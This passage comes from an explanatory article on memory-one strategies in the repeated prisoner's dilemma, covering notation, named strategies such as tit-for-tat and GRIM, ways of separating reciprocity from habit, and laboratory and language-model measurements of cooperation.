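# Memory-one strategies and the measurement of reciprocity in repeated games

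## Repeated dilemmas and reciprocity

A memory-one strategy uses five probabilities to describe how someone plays a repeated game: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Biologists and economists use these strategies to study reciprocity, the practice of treating others according to how they have treated you. More recently, researchers have begun measuring the same five probabilities in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) sent about 40,000 separate requests to such models to find out how each one responds to cooperation and to exploitation. Their experiments, like much of the field, use the prisoner's dilemma.

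### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives the example of two researchers, Alice and Bob, who meet before submitting their papers and can each share or withhold their results. They do better if both share than if both withhold, but each does best by withholding while the other shares.

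Four letters stand for the payoffs. T goes to a player who defects on a cooperator, R to each player when both cooperate, P to each when both defect, and S to a player who cooperates with a defector. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, your payoff comes first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

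Any game with T > R > P > S has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The textbook chapter adds a second condition, 2R > T + S, which rules out games where the players would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. With the usual values, each player earns 6 points from two rounds of mutual cooperation, but only 5 from exploiting the other player once and being exploited once.

Many papers use a simpler version, the donation game. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, for instance, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player a benefit b, which is larger than 1. The four payoffs are then b, b − 1, 0 and −1, in the same descending order.

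Two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Game theorists therefore say that defection dominates cooperation. Both players can reason this way, and so both end up with 1.

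A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting, so this is not an equilibrium either. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium of the single round, even though both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

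A round has four possible outcomes, each written from one player's point of view with that player's move first. CD means "I cooperated, the other defected". The other player would write the same round as DC.

### What changes when the players meet again

When the same two players face the same choice repeatedly, the payoffs within each round stay the same, but a move can now affect what the other player does later, which the dominance argument leaves out.

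To work out how much the future is worth, one has to know how long the game will last. The standard device is a stopping probability, w. After each round the game ends with probability w and goes on with probability 1 − w. The first round always takes place, the second takes place with probability 1 − w, the third with probability (1 − w)², and so on. The expected number of rounds is the sum of these:

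1 + (1 − w) + (1 − w)² + … = 1/w

If the stopping probability w is 0.01, the game lasts 100 rounds on average, and if w is 0.5, it lasts two on average. At w = 1 the game has a single round, and as w approaches 0 it becomes the infinitely repeated game, which theorists like because the first few rounds usually stop mattering. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* calculates with the continuation probability, 1 − w, and some of the older literature uses w for the probability of another round.

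Suppose the other player cooperates until you defect once, and from then on always defects. If you always cooperate, you earn 3 points a round for an expected 1/w rounds, or 3/w in total. If you defect in the first round, you earn 5 points. Your best option after that is to keep defecting, which earns 1 point in each of the expected 1/w − 1 remaining rounds, for a total of 4 + 1/w. At w = 0.01, cooperation earns an expected 300 points and defection 104. At w = 0.8, when the game will probably end after this round, cooperation earns 3.75 and defection 5.25. The two are equal at w = 0.5. So a player who cares only about their own points should cooperate with this opponent in a long game and defect in a short one.

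The random ending matters because it removes an argument for defecting in every round. If both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds, then round ten is the same as a single-round dilemma, and both should defect in it. Nothing a player does in round nine can then change round ten, so both should defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It doesn't work with a stopping probability, because there is no round that the players know to be the last. At w = 0.01, a pair who have just begun round 51 can still expect to play 100 rounds, counting that one.

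Pal and colleagues tried both versions on five language models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played against itself and the other four. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected only in the last round of each game, and the other four models still cooperated throughout. So none of the models carried backward induction back to the first round. The four that cooperated in round ten also missed the much easier inference that defecting in a known last round yields a higher payoff whatever one believes about the other player.

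A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if the future matters enough. *Direct Reciprocity* points out that the theorem leaves open how the players are to achieve this cooperation. Repetition also doesn't remove the bad equilibrium in which both players always defect. Against someone who defects in every round no matter what, each act of cooperation loses you a point, so neither player can gain by switching strategy.

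### Direct reciprocity

Biologists studied the same problem in evolution. Helping others reduces the helper's own fitness, so natural selection ought to favour those who accept help and give none. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers modelled how selection can work against cheaters, his term for individuals who don't reciprocate. He applied the model to animals that clean other animals, to the warning calls of birds and to human beings. The political scientist Axelrod and the biologist Hamilton applied game theory to the idea in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). Their paper is a standard reference for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and for tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

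This mechanism is now called direct reciprocity, in which cooperation lasts because each player's present move affects how the same partner will treat them later. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, base it on repeated interactions between two players. It is "direct" because it involves only those two, and cases where a third party rewards a player for a good reputation need a different theory.

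Besides repetition, the mechanism requires the possibility of retaliation, according to *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*. If an opponent tosses a coin before every round and cooperates on heads, your best move is to defect in every round, however many you play, because nothing you do affects the toss. The same is true against an opponent who always cooperates. You have a selfish reason to cooperate only if your opponent's moves depend on yours.

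This condition is demanding for an animal. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, note that individuals have to keep track of past interactions and find the right response to them. Still, researchers have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain a range of behaviour. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* mentions vampire bats that share food, sticklebacks that take turns inspecting a predator, and people who exchange favours.

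### Strategies, histories and errors

If reciprocity lies in how a player's moves depend on the past, then measuring it means describing that dependence. In a repeated game, a strategy gives the probability that a player will cooperate in the next round after each possible history of play. It has to cover histories that may never occur, because whether a player gains by defecting depends on how the other player would respond.

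Full strategies are hard to write down because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 histories after one round, 16 after two and 4ⁿ after n, which is 1,048,576 after ten. A full strategy for a ten-round game needs one probability for the opening move, 4 for the second round, 16 for the third and so on up to the tenth, for a total of 349,525.

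A full ten-round strategy is too large to measure in practice. Pal and colleagues put each question to each model 50 times. At that rate, measuring the full strategy would take about 17.5 million requests for a single model, over four hundred times what they used for their whole study. Watching real games is no quicker, since each game follows only one path through the possible histories.

So researchers look for a shorter description of a strategy, most obviously by limiting how far back the player looks. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* justifies the limit partly on practical grounds, since the full set of strategies is virtually infinite, and partly because real players have limited memories. One round of memory is the minimum that allows reciprocity, because a player with no memory can only cooperate at some fixed rate.

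A further complication is that players slip. An execution error is a move that comes out opposite to the one the player intended: someone means to cooperate and defects, or the reverse. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, give each move a small probability e of going wrong in this way. A player who intends to cooperate with probability p then actually cooperates with probability

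(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With an error rate of 1%, a player who always means to cooperate does so 99% of the time, and one who always means to defect cooperates 1% of the time. Someone who sees only the moves can't tell the player who always means to cooperate from one who makes no errors but deliberately defects 1% of the time.

In theory, errors matter because a single one can set off a long run of retaliation. Being told that errors are possible can also change how a player behaves. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment from *Playing repeated games with large language models* by Akata and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, never cooperated again after a single defection by its opponent. When the researchers told the model that the opponent sometimes made mistakes, it would start cooperating again.

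### How a language model plays

Researchers make a language model play by sending it a text prompt that states the rules, the payoffs and some or all of the past moves, and asks for a choice. The label the model returns counts as its move. Pal and colleagues call the two options L and R, to avoid the usual wording of this game, and instruct the model to reply with only the letter of its choice. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the prompt has to include any information about earlier rounds. Experimenters can therefore limit the model to exactly one round of memory by mentioning only the last round, which they can't do with human players. Researchers also set the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and then draws one. If it gives L 70% and R 30% at a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 the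 share of L rises to about 84%, and at 0 the model should pick L every time.

In practice, a temperature of 0 doesn't remove all the variation. Pal and colleagues used it for four of their five models; for GPT-5 they list only a fixed random seed and a high reasoning effort. Most questions drew the same answer in all 50 calls, but Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 calls after the other player had exploited it, and Gemini in 21 of 50 after mutual defection, both at temperature 0. Fontana and colleagues, in *Nicer than humans* (2025), chose to keep the randomness. They ran their models at a temperature of 0.7 and repeated each 100-round game 100 times to average over it. A model's probability of cooperating therefore also depends on its prompt and settings, and a different temperature may well give a different number.

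## The five probabilities of a memory-one strategy

Researchers write the five probabilities of a memory-one strategy as a list:

(p0, pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD)

The first, p0, is the probability of cooperating in round one. Each of the others is the probability of cooperating after the previous round ended in the outcome shown in its label, which lists the player's own move first. So pCD is your probability of cooperating after the other player has exploited you, and pDC is your probability after you have exploited them. Each probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and the five don't have to add up to 1 because each applies to a different situation.

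A player with the strategy (1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1) always cooperates in round one. If the other player defects in that round, the outcome is CD, and the player cooperates in round two with a probability of 20%. If the player then defects while the other cooperates, the outcome is DC, and the player cooperates in round three with a probability of 50%, regardless of what happened in round one. The last four probabilities apply in every round after the first.

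A strategy is deterministic if all five probabilities are 0 or 1, and stochastic otherwise. There are 32 deterministic memory-one strategies, or 16 if you ignore the opening move.

Many authors ignore the opening probability, p0. Baek and colleagues, for instance, write only the four responses, because they study infinitely repeated games with errors, where the opening has no effect on the long-run average. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) defines all five numbers and drops p0 only where the payoffs depend on the four responses alone. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) calls the four responses a "plan" and reserves "strategy" for a plan together with an opening move. The distinction matters in games without errors, where two tit-for-tat players will cooperate in every round if both open with cooperation and defect in every round if both open with defection.

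### Differences in notation

The order and labels of the entries also vary. Santa-Barbara's psychology thesis, *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes* (1971), lists the responses in the order CC, CD, DC, DD in the text but plots them as CC, DD, CD, DC. *Asymmetric Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on BA Scale-Free Network* (2024) labels the entries pR, pS, pT and pP, after the payoff the player has just received. Pal and colleagues use the letters from their prompts, so their pLR is pCD here.

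The most troublesome difference is whose move is written first. Many papers write each outcome from the first player's point of view, even when they are describing the second player. The 2024 network paper does this, so it lists the second player's responses in the order CC, DC, CD, DD, with the opponent's move first in each pair. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) shows that after a round the first player would call CD, the first player uses the second of their four responses and the second player uses the third of theirs.

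Mixing up the two conventions swaps pCD and pDC, which can produce a different strategy. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). Swapping the two entries gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), a player who repeats their own last move. Since this player opens by cooperating, they cooperate forever, even with someone who always defects. In a game with the usual payoffs and a stopping probability of 0.01, tit-for-tat earns an expected 99 points against a player who always defects, and that opponent earns an expected 104. The swapped version earns nothing, and the opponent earns an expected 500.

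The mistake is easy to miss because swapping the entries has no effect on strategies in which they are equal. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* calls these counting strategies, since they depend on how many players cooperated in the last round but not on which ones. Several of the best-known strategies are of this kind, including GRIM and win-stay lose-shift, so code tested only on those two would give the right results even with the entries swapped.

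### The named strategies

Pal and colleagues list the first seven strategies below with their vectors. The Repeat strategy appears elsewhere, including in Glynatsi and colleagues' work on longer memory.

| Strategy | (p0, pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD) | How it plays without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | It cooperates in every round, whatever the other player does. |
| Always defect (ALLD) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | It defects in every round, whatever the other player does. |
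| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | (1, 1, q, 1, q) | It plays like tit-for-tat, but after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. |
| GRIM | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | It cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for good. |
| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | It keeps its move after earning 5 or 3 points, and changes it after earning 1 or 0. |
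| Forgiver | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | It cooperates unless the other player has just exploited it. |
| Repeat | (p0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | It copies its own last move, so the opening decides every later round. |

As Glynatsi and colleagues point out, Repeat is the same as always cooperating or always defecting, depending on its first move. In Axelrod, a Python library of strategies for this game, Repeat cooperates on its first move with probability 0.6, a value that a comment in the code describes as arbitrary.

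The generosity q also needs a value. Pal and colleagues ask only that it be small and above zero. The Axelrod library by default takes the smaller of two quantities:

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these come to 1/3 and 1/2, so generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in three. In a donation game with cost c and benefit b, both equal 1 − c/b, the value Baek and colleagues use. If the benefit is three times the cost, the player forgives two defections in three. Strategies called "generous tit-for-tat" can therefore forgive at quite different rates.

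Other names are even less reliable, so it's safer to compare vectors. Pal and colleagues note that Forgiver is also called "Firm but Fair". The library has a strategy of that name too, but its pDD is 2/3 instead of 1, even though it is described as cooperating except after being exploited. The abbreviation WSLS can also stand for "win-shift lose-stay", whose responses, (0, 1, 1, 0), are the opposite of those of win-stay lose-shift.

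### Why GRIM needs only one round of memory

GRIM needs to remember only the previous round, although people usually describe it as a player who never forgets a defection. Its own move in that round shows whether anyone defected earlier in the game.

Suppose the other player defects in round two and cooperates in every other round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other player | C | D | C | C | C |
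| GRIM | C | C | D | D | D |
| Outcome for GRIM | CC | CD | DC | DC | DC |

As long as both players cooperate, the outcome is CC and GRIM cooperates again. The other player's defection in round two makes the outcome CD, and since pCD is 0, GRIM defects in round three. From then on its own last move is always a defection, so the outcome can only be DC or DD, and GRIM defects after both. In round five, GRIM's move depends only on the outcome of round four, but that outcome includes its own defection, which could only have happened if the other player had defected at some point.

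This works only if GRIM never makes a move by mistake. If it defects by mistake while the other player cooperates, the outcome is DC, the same as when GRIM is punishing an earlier defection. It therefore keeps defecting against a player who has never defected. A player who remembered every round and punished only the other's defections would go back to cooperating.

Mistakes can also end the grudge. If GRIM means to defect but cooperates by accident, and the other player cooperates in the same round, the outcome is CC and GRIM starts cooperating again. With an error rate of 1% and an opponent who always tries to cooperate, this happens about once in every hundred rounds. A GRIM player who remembered the whole game would never cooperate on purpose again. So once errors are possible, "defect forever after the first defection" and (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) are no longer the same strategy.

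Two GRIM players do badly under these conditions. At an error rate of 1%, a period of mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average before one of them slips. After that, both intend to defect, and they return to cooperation only if both slip in the same round, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any given round. Baek and colleagues call GRIM a self-defector because its rate of cooperation with a copy of itself approaches zero as errors become rarer.

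Win-stay lose-shift has the same responses as GRIM except that pDD is 1, which lets two such players recover quickly from a mistake. If one defects by mistake, that player sees DC and the other sees CD. Both defect in the next round, which gives DD, and then both cooperate. Without another error, they miss two rounds of mutual cooperation.

### Reactive strategies

A reactive strategy depends only on the other player's last move, so pCC = pDC and pCD = pDD, and two responses and an opening move describe the player completely. Baek and colleagues also call these strategies "memory-1/2". The first four strategies in the table of named strategies are reactive and the last four aren't. Only four of the 16 deterministic sets of responses are reactive: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and anti-tit-for-tat, which has the responses (0, 1, 0, 1) and so cooperates only after the other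 player has defected.

Baek and colleagues consider reactive strategies a reasonable subset to study because a player's payoff depends heavily on what the other player does. But a reactive player can't take their own last move into account, so they have to respond to being exploited in the same way as to mutual defection, and to mutual cooperation in the same way as to having exploited someone. They therefore can't play Forgiver, which defects after CD and cooperates after DD, or GRIM, which uses its own last move to keep defecting after the first defection.

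Describing a player who isn't reactive by only two responses, one to cooperation and one to defection, can be badly misleading. After the other player cooperates, win-stay lose-shift cooperates if it cooperated itself and defects if it defected. After the other player defects, it does the reverse. If all four outcomes were equally common, it would cooperate half the time after either move, so a deterministic strategy would look the same on this measure as a player tossing a coin.

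Glynatsi and colleagues also use self-reactive strategies, which depend only on the player's own last move. Examples are Repeat and Alternator, which cooperates and defects in turn. A strategy is both reactive and self-reactive only if all four response probabilities are equal, which means the player ignores past moves.

### Where the five numbers come from

Psychologists measured the four responses in people before theorists treated them as strategies. Anatol Rapoport, who later won Axelrod's computer tournament with tit-for-tat, and Albert Chammah calculated them in 1965 from long series of games between volunteers. Santa-Barbara gives their symbols and names:

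| Symbol | Response | Name | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | pCC | Trustworthiness | Willingness to continue mutual cooperation |
| y | pCD | Forgiveness | Willingness to go on cooperating after a loss |
| z | pDC | Repentance | Willingness to stop a successful exploitation |
| w | pDD | Trust | Willingness to break a deadlock |

Their w is unrelated to the stopping probability. The names also depend on the payoffs. In the game of Chicken, where mutual defection is worse than being exploited, they interpreted y as appeasement, since a player may keep cooperating out of fear that retaliation would lead to mutual defection.

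According to Santa-Barbara, trustworthiness was usually the highest of the four in the prisoner's dilemma, rising from about 65% to between 80% and 90% over 300 rounds. Forgiveness ranged from 29% to 45% depending on the payoffs, repentance was similar, and trust ranged from 5% to 30%. Trustworthiness may have risen without individual players changing, because pairs who had settled into mutual cooperation supplied a growing share of the CC rounds.

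The trustworthiness of two people who played each other was strongly correlated, at 0.79 on average, but the correlation between the two players was often negative for forgiveness and for repentance. Santa-Barbara suggests that forgiveness may therefore reveal more about the player than about the game.

Few researchers followed up on these measures at the time. Santa-Barbara thinks one reason was that stable estimates needed many rounds or subjects, and notes that most studies reported only how often people cooperated overall. He describes a 1969 experiment by Swingle in Montreal, in which English and French Canadians played 100 rounds against a simulated opponent whom they believed to be English or French Canadian. The groups didn't differ in their overall rate of cooperation, but forgiveness towards "French" opponents rose from the first 50 rounds to the second, while forgiveness towards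 "English" ones fell.

Between 1989 and 1993, the evolutionary theorists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund started from the probabilities, rather than calculating them from what people had done, and studied which strategies would spread in a population where successful players leave more offspring. The Axelrod library cites a 1989 publication for reactive strategies and one from 1990 for general memory-one strategies. Nowak and Sigmund's paper on tit-for-tat in mixed populations followed in 1992, and in 1993 they reported that win-stay lose-shift outperforms tit-for-tat. The strategies now associated with these two papers, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, were not entirely new. Pal and colleagues also cite a 1985 paper by Molander for generous tit-for-tat, and the library cites a 1989 paper by Kraines for win-stay lose-shift, under the name Pavlov.

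In 2012, Press and Dyson gave theorists another reason to concentrate on one round of memory. They proved that if you use a memory-one strategy in an infinitely repeated game, a longer memory gives your opponent no special power over your score. As *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* explains, for any opponent with a longer memory, there is a memory-one opponent against whom you would earn the same average.

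### Simple rules that don't fit

Some simple rules have no memory-one vector. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only if the other player has defected twice in a row. After a CD round, a player following this rule cooperates if the round before was CC but defects if it was also CD, so no single value of pCD gives the right move in both cases.

Setting pCD to 0.5 doesn't solve the problem. Against an opponent who defects every second round, tit-for-two-tats never retaliates, whereas a player with a pCD of 0.5 retaliates about half the time after being exploited.

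For a similar reason, two-tits-for-tat, which punishes each defection twice, is not a memory-one strategy. If the other player defects once and then cooperates, the outcomes are CD, DC and DC, after which the rule cooperates. It would need a pDC of 0 after the first DC and 1 after the second.

*Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) lists how much memory each of more than 130 programmed strategies needs. Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift need one round, and tit-for-two-tats and two-tits-for-tat need two. Spiteful tit-for-tat, which plays tit-for-tat until the other player defects twice in a row and then defects forever, needs unlimited memory. Unlike GRIM's, its own last defection doesn't show that permanent punishment has begun, because it might be an ordinary tit-for-tat response.

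A memory-one strategy also cannot depend on the round number. When Pal and colleagues announced that the game would last ten rounds, GPT-5 defected only in the last. Reproducing this behavior would require a pCC of 1 up to round nine and 0 in round ten.

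## Which patterns in the probabilities count as reciprocity

A player reciprocates if the partner's move changes what the player does next. Tit-for-tat clearly does this, while always defecting clearly does not. Most real players are harder to judge because their own last move also affects what they do next. Someone who cooperates 90% of the time after CC, 30% after CD or DC and 10% after DD might be responding to the partner, repeating their own habits, or both. Simple arithmetic on the last four probabilities separates the two effects. The opening probability is left out because the player has nothing to respond to yet.

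### Splitting the four responses

The four responses of a memory-one strategy form a two-by-two layout, with the player's own last move as one factor and the partner's last move as the other. An agronomist can use the same layout to test how water and fertiliser affect a crop, by planting one plot with both, one with neither, one with only water and one with only fertiliser.

To isolate the partner's influence, keep the player's own move fixed. If the player has just cooperated, a partner who cooperated instead of defecting raises the player's chance of cooperating next by pCC − pCD. If the player has just defected, the same change raises it by pDC − pDD. The partner effect is the average of these two differences:

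partner effect = ½ [(pCC − pCD) + (pDC − pDD)]

The own-move effect keeps the partner's move fixed and compares a player who has just cooperated with one who has just defected:

own-move effect = ½ [(pCC − pDC) + (pCD − pDD)]

What remains is the interaction. It is positive if the partner's move raises cooperation more when the player has just cooperated than when the player has just defected:

interaction = ½ [(pCC − pCD) − (pDC − pDD)]

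Each of the three effects can range from −1 to 1. Together with the average of the four responses, they contain the same information as the original numbers. For example, pCC equals that average plus half the sum of the three effects.

| Strategy | (pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD) | Partner effect | Own-move effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
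| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GRIM | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forgiver | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

GRIM has a partner effect of only 0.5 because it stops responding to its partner's moves once GRIM itself has defected. Forgiver's own-move effect is negative because, after its partner defects, Forgiver cooperates if it also defected but defects if it cooperated.

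The partner effect minus the own-move effect equals pDC − pCD. So a player who is equally likely to cooperate after CD and after DC gives equal weight to their own previous move and their partner's.

### Is win-stay lose-shift reciprocal?

Win-stay lose-shift has a partner effect of zero, which normally means that a player ignores the partner. But it does respond to the partner. The partner's cooperation makes it cooperate if it has just cooperated and defect if it has just defected, and these two responses cancel out.

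Whether win-stay lose-shift counts as reciprocity depends on which definition you use. It fits the definition of direct reciprocity because your present move affects its later moves. If you both cooperated in the last round and you defect in this one, it defects in the next.

Win-stay lose-shift doesn't fit the everyday idea of treating others as they have treated you. If it defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates, it keeps defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Against someone who always defects, it cooperates every second round.

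The average doesn't show this, so it's better to report the two differences separately. For win-stay lose-shift, pCC − pCD is 1 and pDC − pDD is −1. Tit-for-tat has 1 and 1, GRIM has 1 and 0, and a player who ignores the partner has 0 and 0. When two players are cooperating steadily, a player who defects lowers the other's probability of cooperating in the next round by the other's pCC − pCD. The partner effect gives equal weight to pDC − pDD, even if the player never defects and so never faces those situations.

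### Forgiveness, remorse and restarting

A single probability is rarely enough to justify reading a high pCD as forgiveness, a high pDC as remorse or a high pDD as a willingness to restart cooperation, though these readings are convenient and Rapoport and Chammah made much the same ones.

A player can be called forgiving only if pCD is below pCC, so that they sometimes retaliate. Someone who always cooperates has a pCD of 1 but isn't forgiving anything, since they would have cooperated whatever the partner did. The same is true of Repeat once it has started cooperating.

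Remorse is harder to identify. Tit-for-tat has a pDC of 1 because it copies the partner's cooperation, whether its own defection was a mistake, a punishment or an attempt to exploit. Comparing pDC with pCC helps a little, because the partner cooperated in both cases and only the player's own move differs. A player who wanted to make up for a defection should cooperate at least as readily after DC as after CC.

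Someone who tosses a coin in every round cooperates after half of all mutual defections without meaning to restart cooperation. A high pDD therefore suggests a deliberate attempt to restart it only if the player cooperates less often after at least one other outcome.

### What people do after each outcome

Economists have run many laboratory experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The participants, usually students, play for money against an anonymous partner. After a random number of rounds the game ends and they start another, typically with someone new. The instructions normally avoid words such as "cooperate" and "defect".

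Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, reanalysed four of these experiments, with 748 participants and about 37,000 decisions. They covered 18 treatments, which differed in their payoffs and in the chance of another round. He used only the second half of each experiment, when people had largely finished learning the game. On average their responses were close to

(pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD) = (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1)

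He calls this pattern semi-grim. Like GRIM, these players cooperate after mutual cooperation and rarely after mutual defection, but they also sometimes cooperate after a round in which only one player defected, which GRIM never does. In most treatments, they cooperated after 20% to 50% of such rounds.

Breitmoser notes that Rapoport and Mowshowitz had already found this ordering in 1966, with responses of (0.81, 0.43, 0.37, 0.22). It also appears when players' moves are subject to error. An earlier version of the paper (Breitmoser 2012) included five treatments in which the experimenters had added random errors to people's moves, and in all five the rates after CD and DC were within nine percentage points of each other.

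By these figures, people show little remorse and seldom restart cooperation. Someone who has just exploited a cooperator defects again about 70% of the time. If two such players have just defected on each other, both cooperate in the next round only 1% of the time.

Breitmoser's phrase "no reciprocity" refers to the equal cooperation rates after CD and DC. A player whose partner has just exploited them is as likely to cooperate as a player who has just exploited their partner. With tit-for-tat, the rates would be 0 after CD and 1 after DC.

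Equal rates mean that the partner effect and the own-move effect are the same size, not that people ignore their partners. With Breitmoser's averages, each effect is 0.4. A person who has just cooperated does so again 90% of the time if the partner cooperated and 30% if the partner defected. This difference gives a self-interested partner a good reason to keep cooperating, which is what direct reciprocity requires. Breitmoser's narrower finding is that, on average, people don't respond more strongly to the partner's last move than to their own.

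He also had a theoretical reason to expect pCD and pDC to be equal. His model assumes that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation pays better. As long as pCC is higher than pDD, cooperation pays better when the partner is also likely to cooperate. Suppose that everyone had a pCD of 0.2 and a pDC of 0.6. After a mismatch, the exploited player would face a partner with a 60% chance of cooperating, while the exploiter would face one with a 20% chance. The exploited player would then have more reason to cooperate, so pCD should be higher than pDC, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming a higher pCD leads to the same kind of contradiction, so the model is consistent only if the two rates are equal.

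This argument assumes that both players use the same strategy and know roughly how likely the other is to cooperate. Both assumptions are doubtful in an experiment where people keep meeting strangers.

### How equal the middle rates are

Breitmoser tested the equality separately in the 17 treatments with enough cooperation to analyse. At a strict 1% significance threshold, he rejected it in only four, all from one experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette. In all four, people cooperated more after DC than after CD, as tit-for-tat players would.

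Failing to reject equality is weak evidence that the rates are equal, because each treatment had between 20 and 60 participants and mismatches are fairly rare. Estimated cooperation is higher after DC than after CD in 16 of the 17 treatments, by about eight percentage points on average. If the true rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. So even the average person seems to respond slightly more to the partner's move than to their own.

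People adjust their opening move to the game much more than their later responses. Breitmoser found that cooperation in the first round reaches 50% once the chance of another round exceeds roughly

(T + P − S − R) / (T − S)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this continuation probability is 0.6. Cooperating with a partner who plays GRIM, and so never cooperates again after a defection, is already worthwhile at 0.5, so people want a longer expected game than the GRIM calculation requires. One reason may be that this calculation leaves out S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, which a player has to take into account when unsure that the partner will cooperate.

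*Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) presents a predictive model based on the same idea. Only the first move of each game changes with the payoffs and experience. After that, simulated players nearly always cooperate after CC and defect after DD, and they cooperate with a probability of about one third after a mismatch. The data came from 17 papers and covered 161 sessions, 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. For sessions not used to fit it, the model predicted average cooperation at least as well as machine-learning methods with more parameters.

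Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also tried giving the model different types of player, but this didn't noticeably improve its predictions. We can't infer much about individuals from this, because they were predicting averages and only about 14% of the observations followed a mismatch. A model could predict the overall cooperation rate well and still be wrong about who cooperates after CD and who after DC. The two researchers also don't claim that people consciously randomise. Participants might be unsure what to do.

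These results are also not fully independent, because Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder drew most of their sessions from a collection by Dal Bó and Fréchette that includes data from all four experiments Breitmoser reanalysed.

### One kind of player or several

An average of (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) doesn't show that anyone plays that way. Suppose everyone in a population always cooperates, always defects or plays tit-for-tat. You collect 100 rounds in which one player cooperated and the other defected, so each round is CD for the first and DC for the second.

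Suppose that 70 of the 100 exploited players play tit-for-tat and 30 always cooperate, so 30% cooperate in the next round. Suppose also that 30 of the 100 exploiters play tit-for-tat and were retaliating against someone who had gone back to cooperating, while the other 70 always defect. Again, 30% cooperate in the next round. Everyone cooperates after CC, and nobody does after DD. The pooled cooperation rates are therefore (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0), although no one in the population plays semi-grim or randomises.

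This happens because the rounds used to estimate pDC and pCD come from different mixes of people. Constant defectors often exploit others and are hardly ever exploited, so they pull pDC down. Constant cooperators are exploited but never exploit, so they push pCD up. Pooling the two groups creates an own-move effect that neither group has. In the example, this effect is just large enough to hide the tit-for-tat players' higher pDC.

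Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found signs of this in real data. They used data from Dal Bó and Fréchette's collection, covering 1,734 players who made 145,802 choices in 32 treatments from 12 papers. They calculated all five cooperation rates for each player, then applied k-means clustering, which sorts players into a chosen number of groups so that each player is close to their group's average. With five groups, they got the following types. The effects in the last two columns follow from the types' rates.

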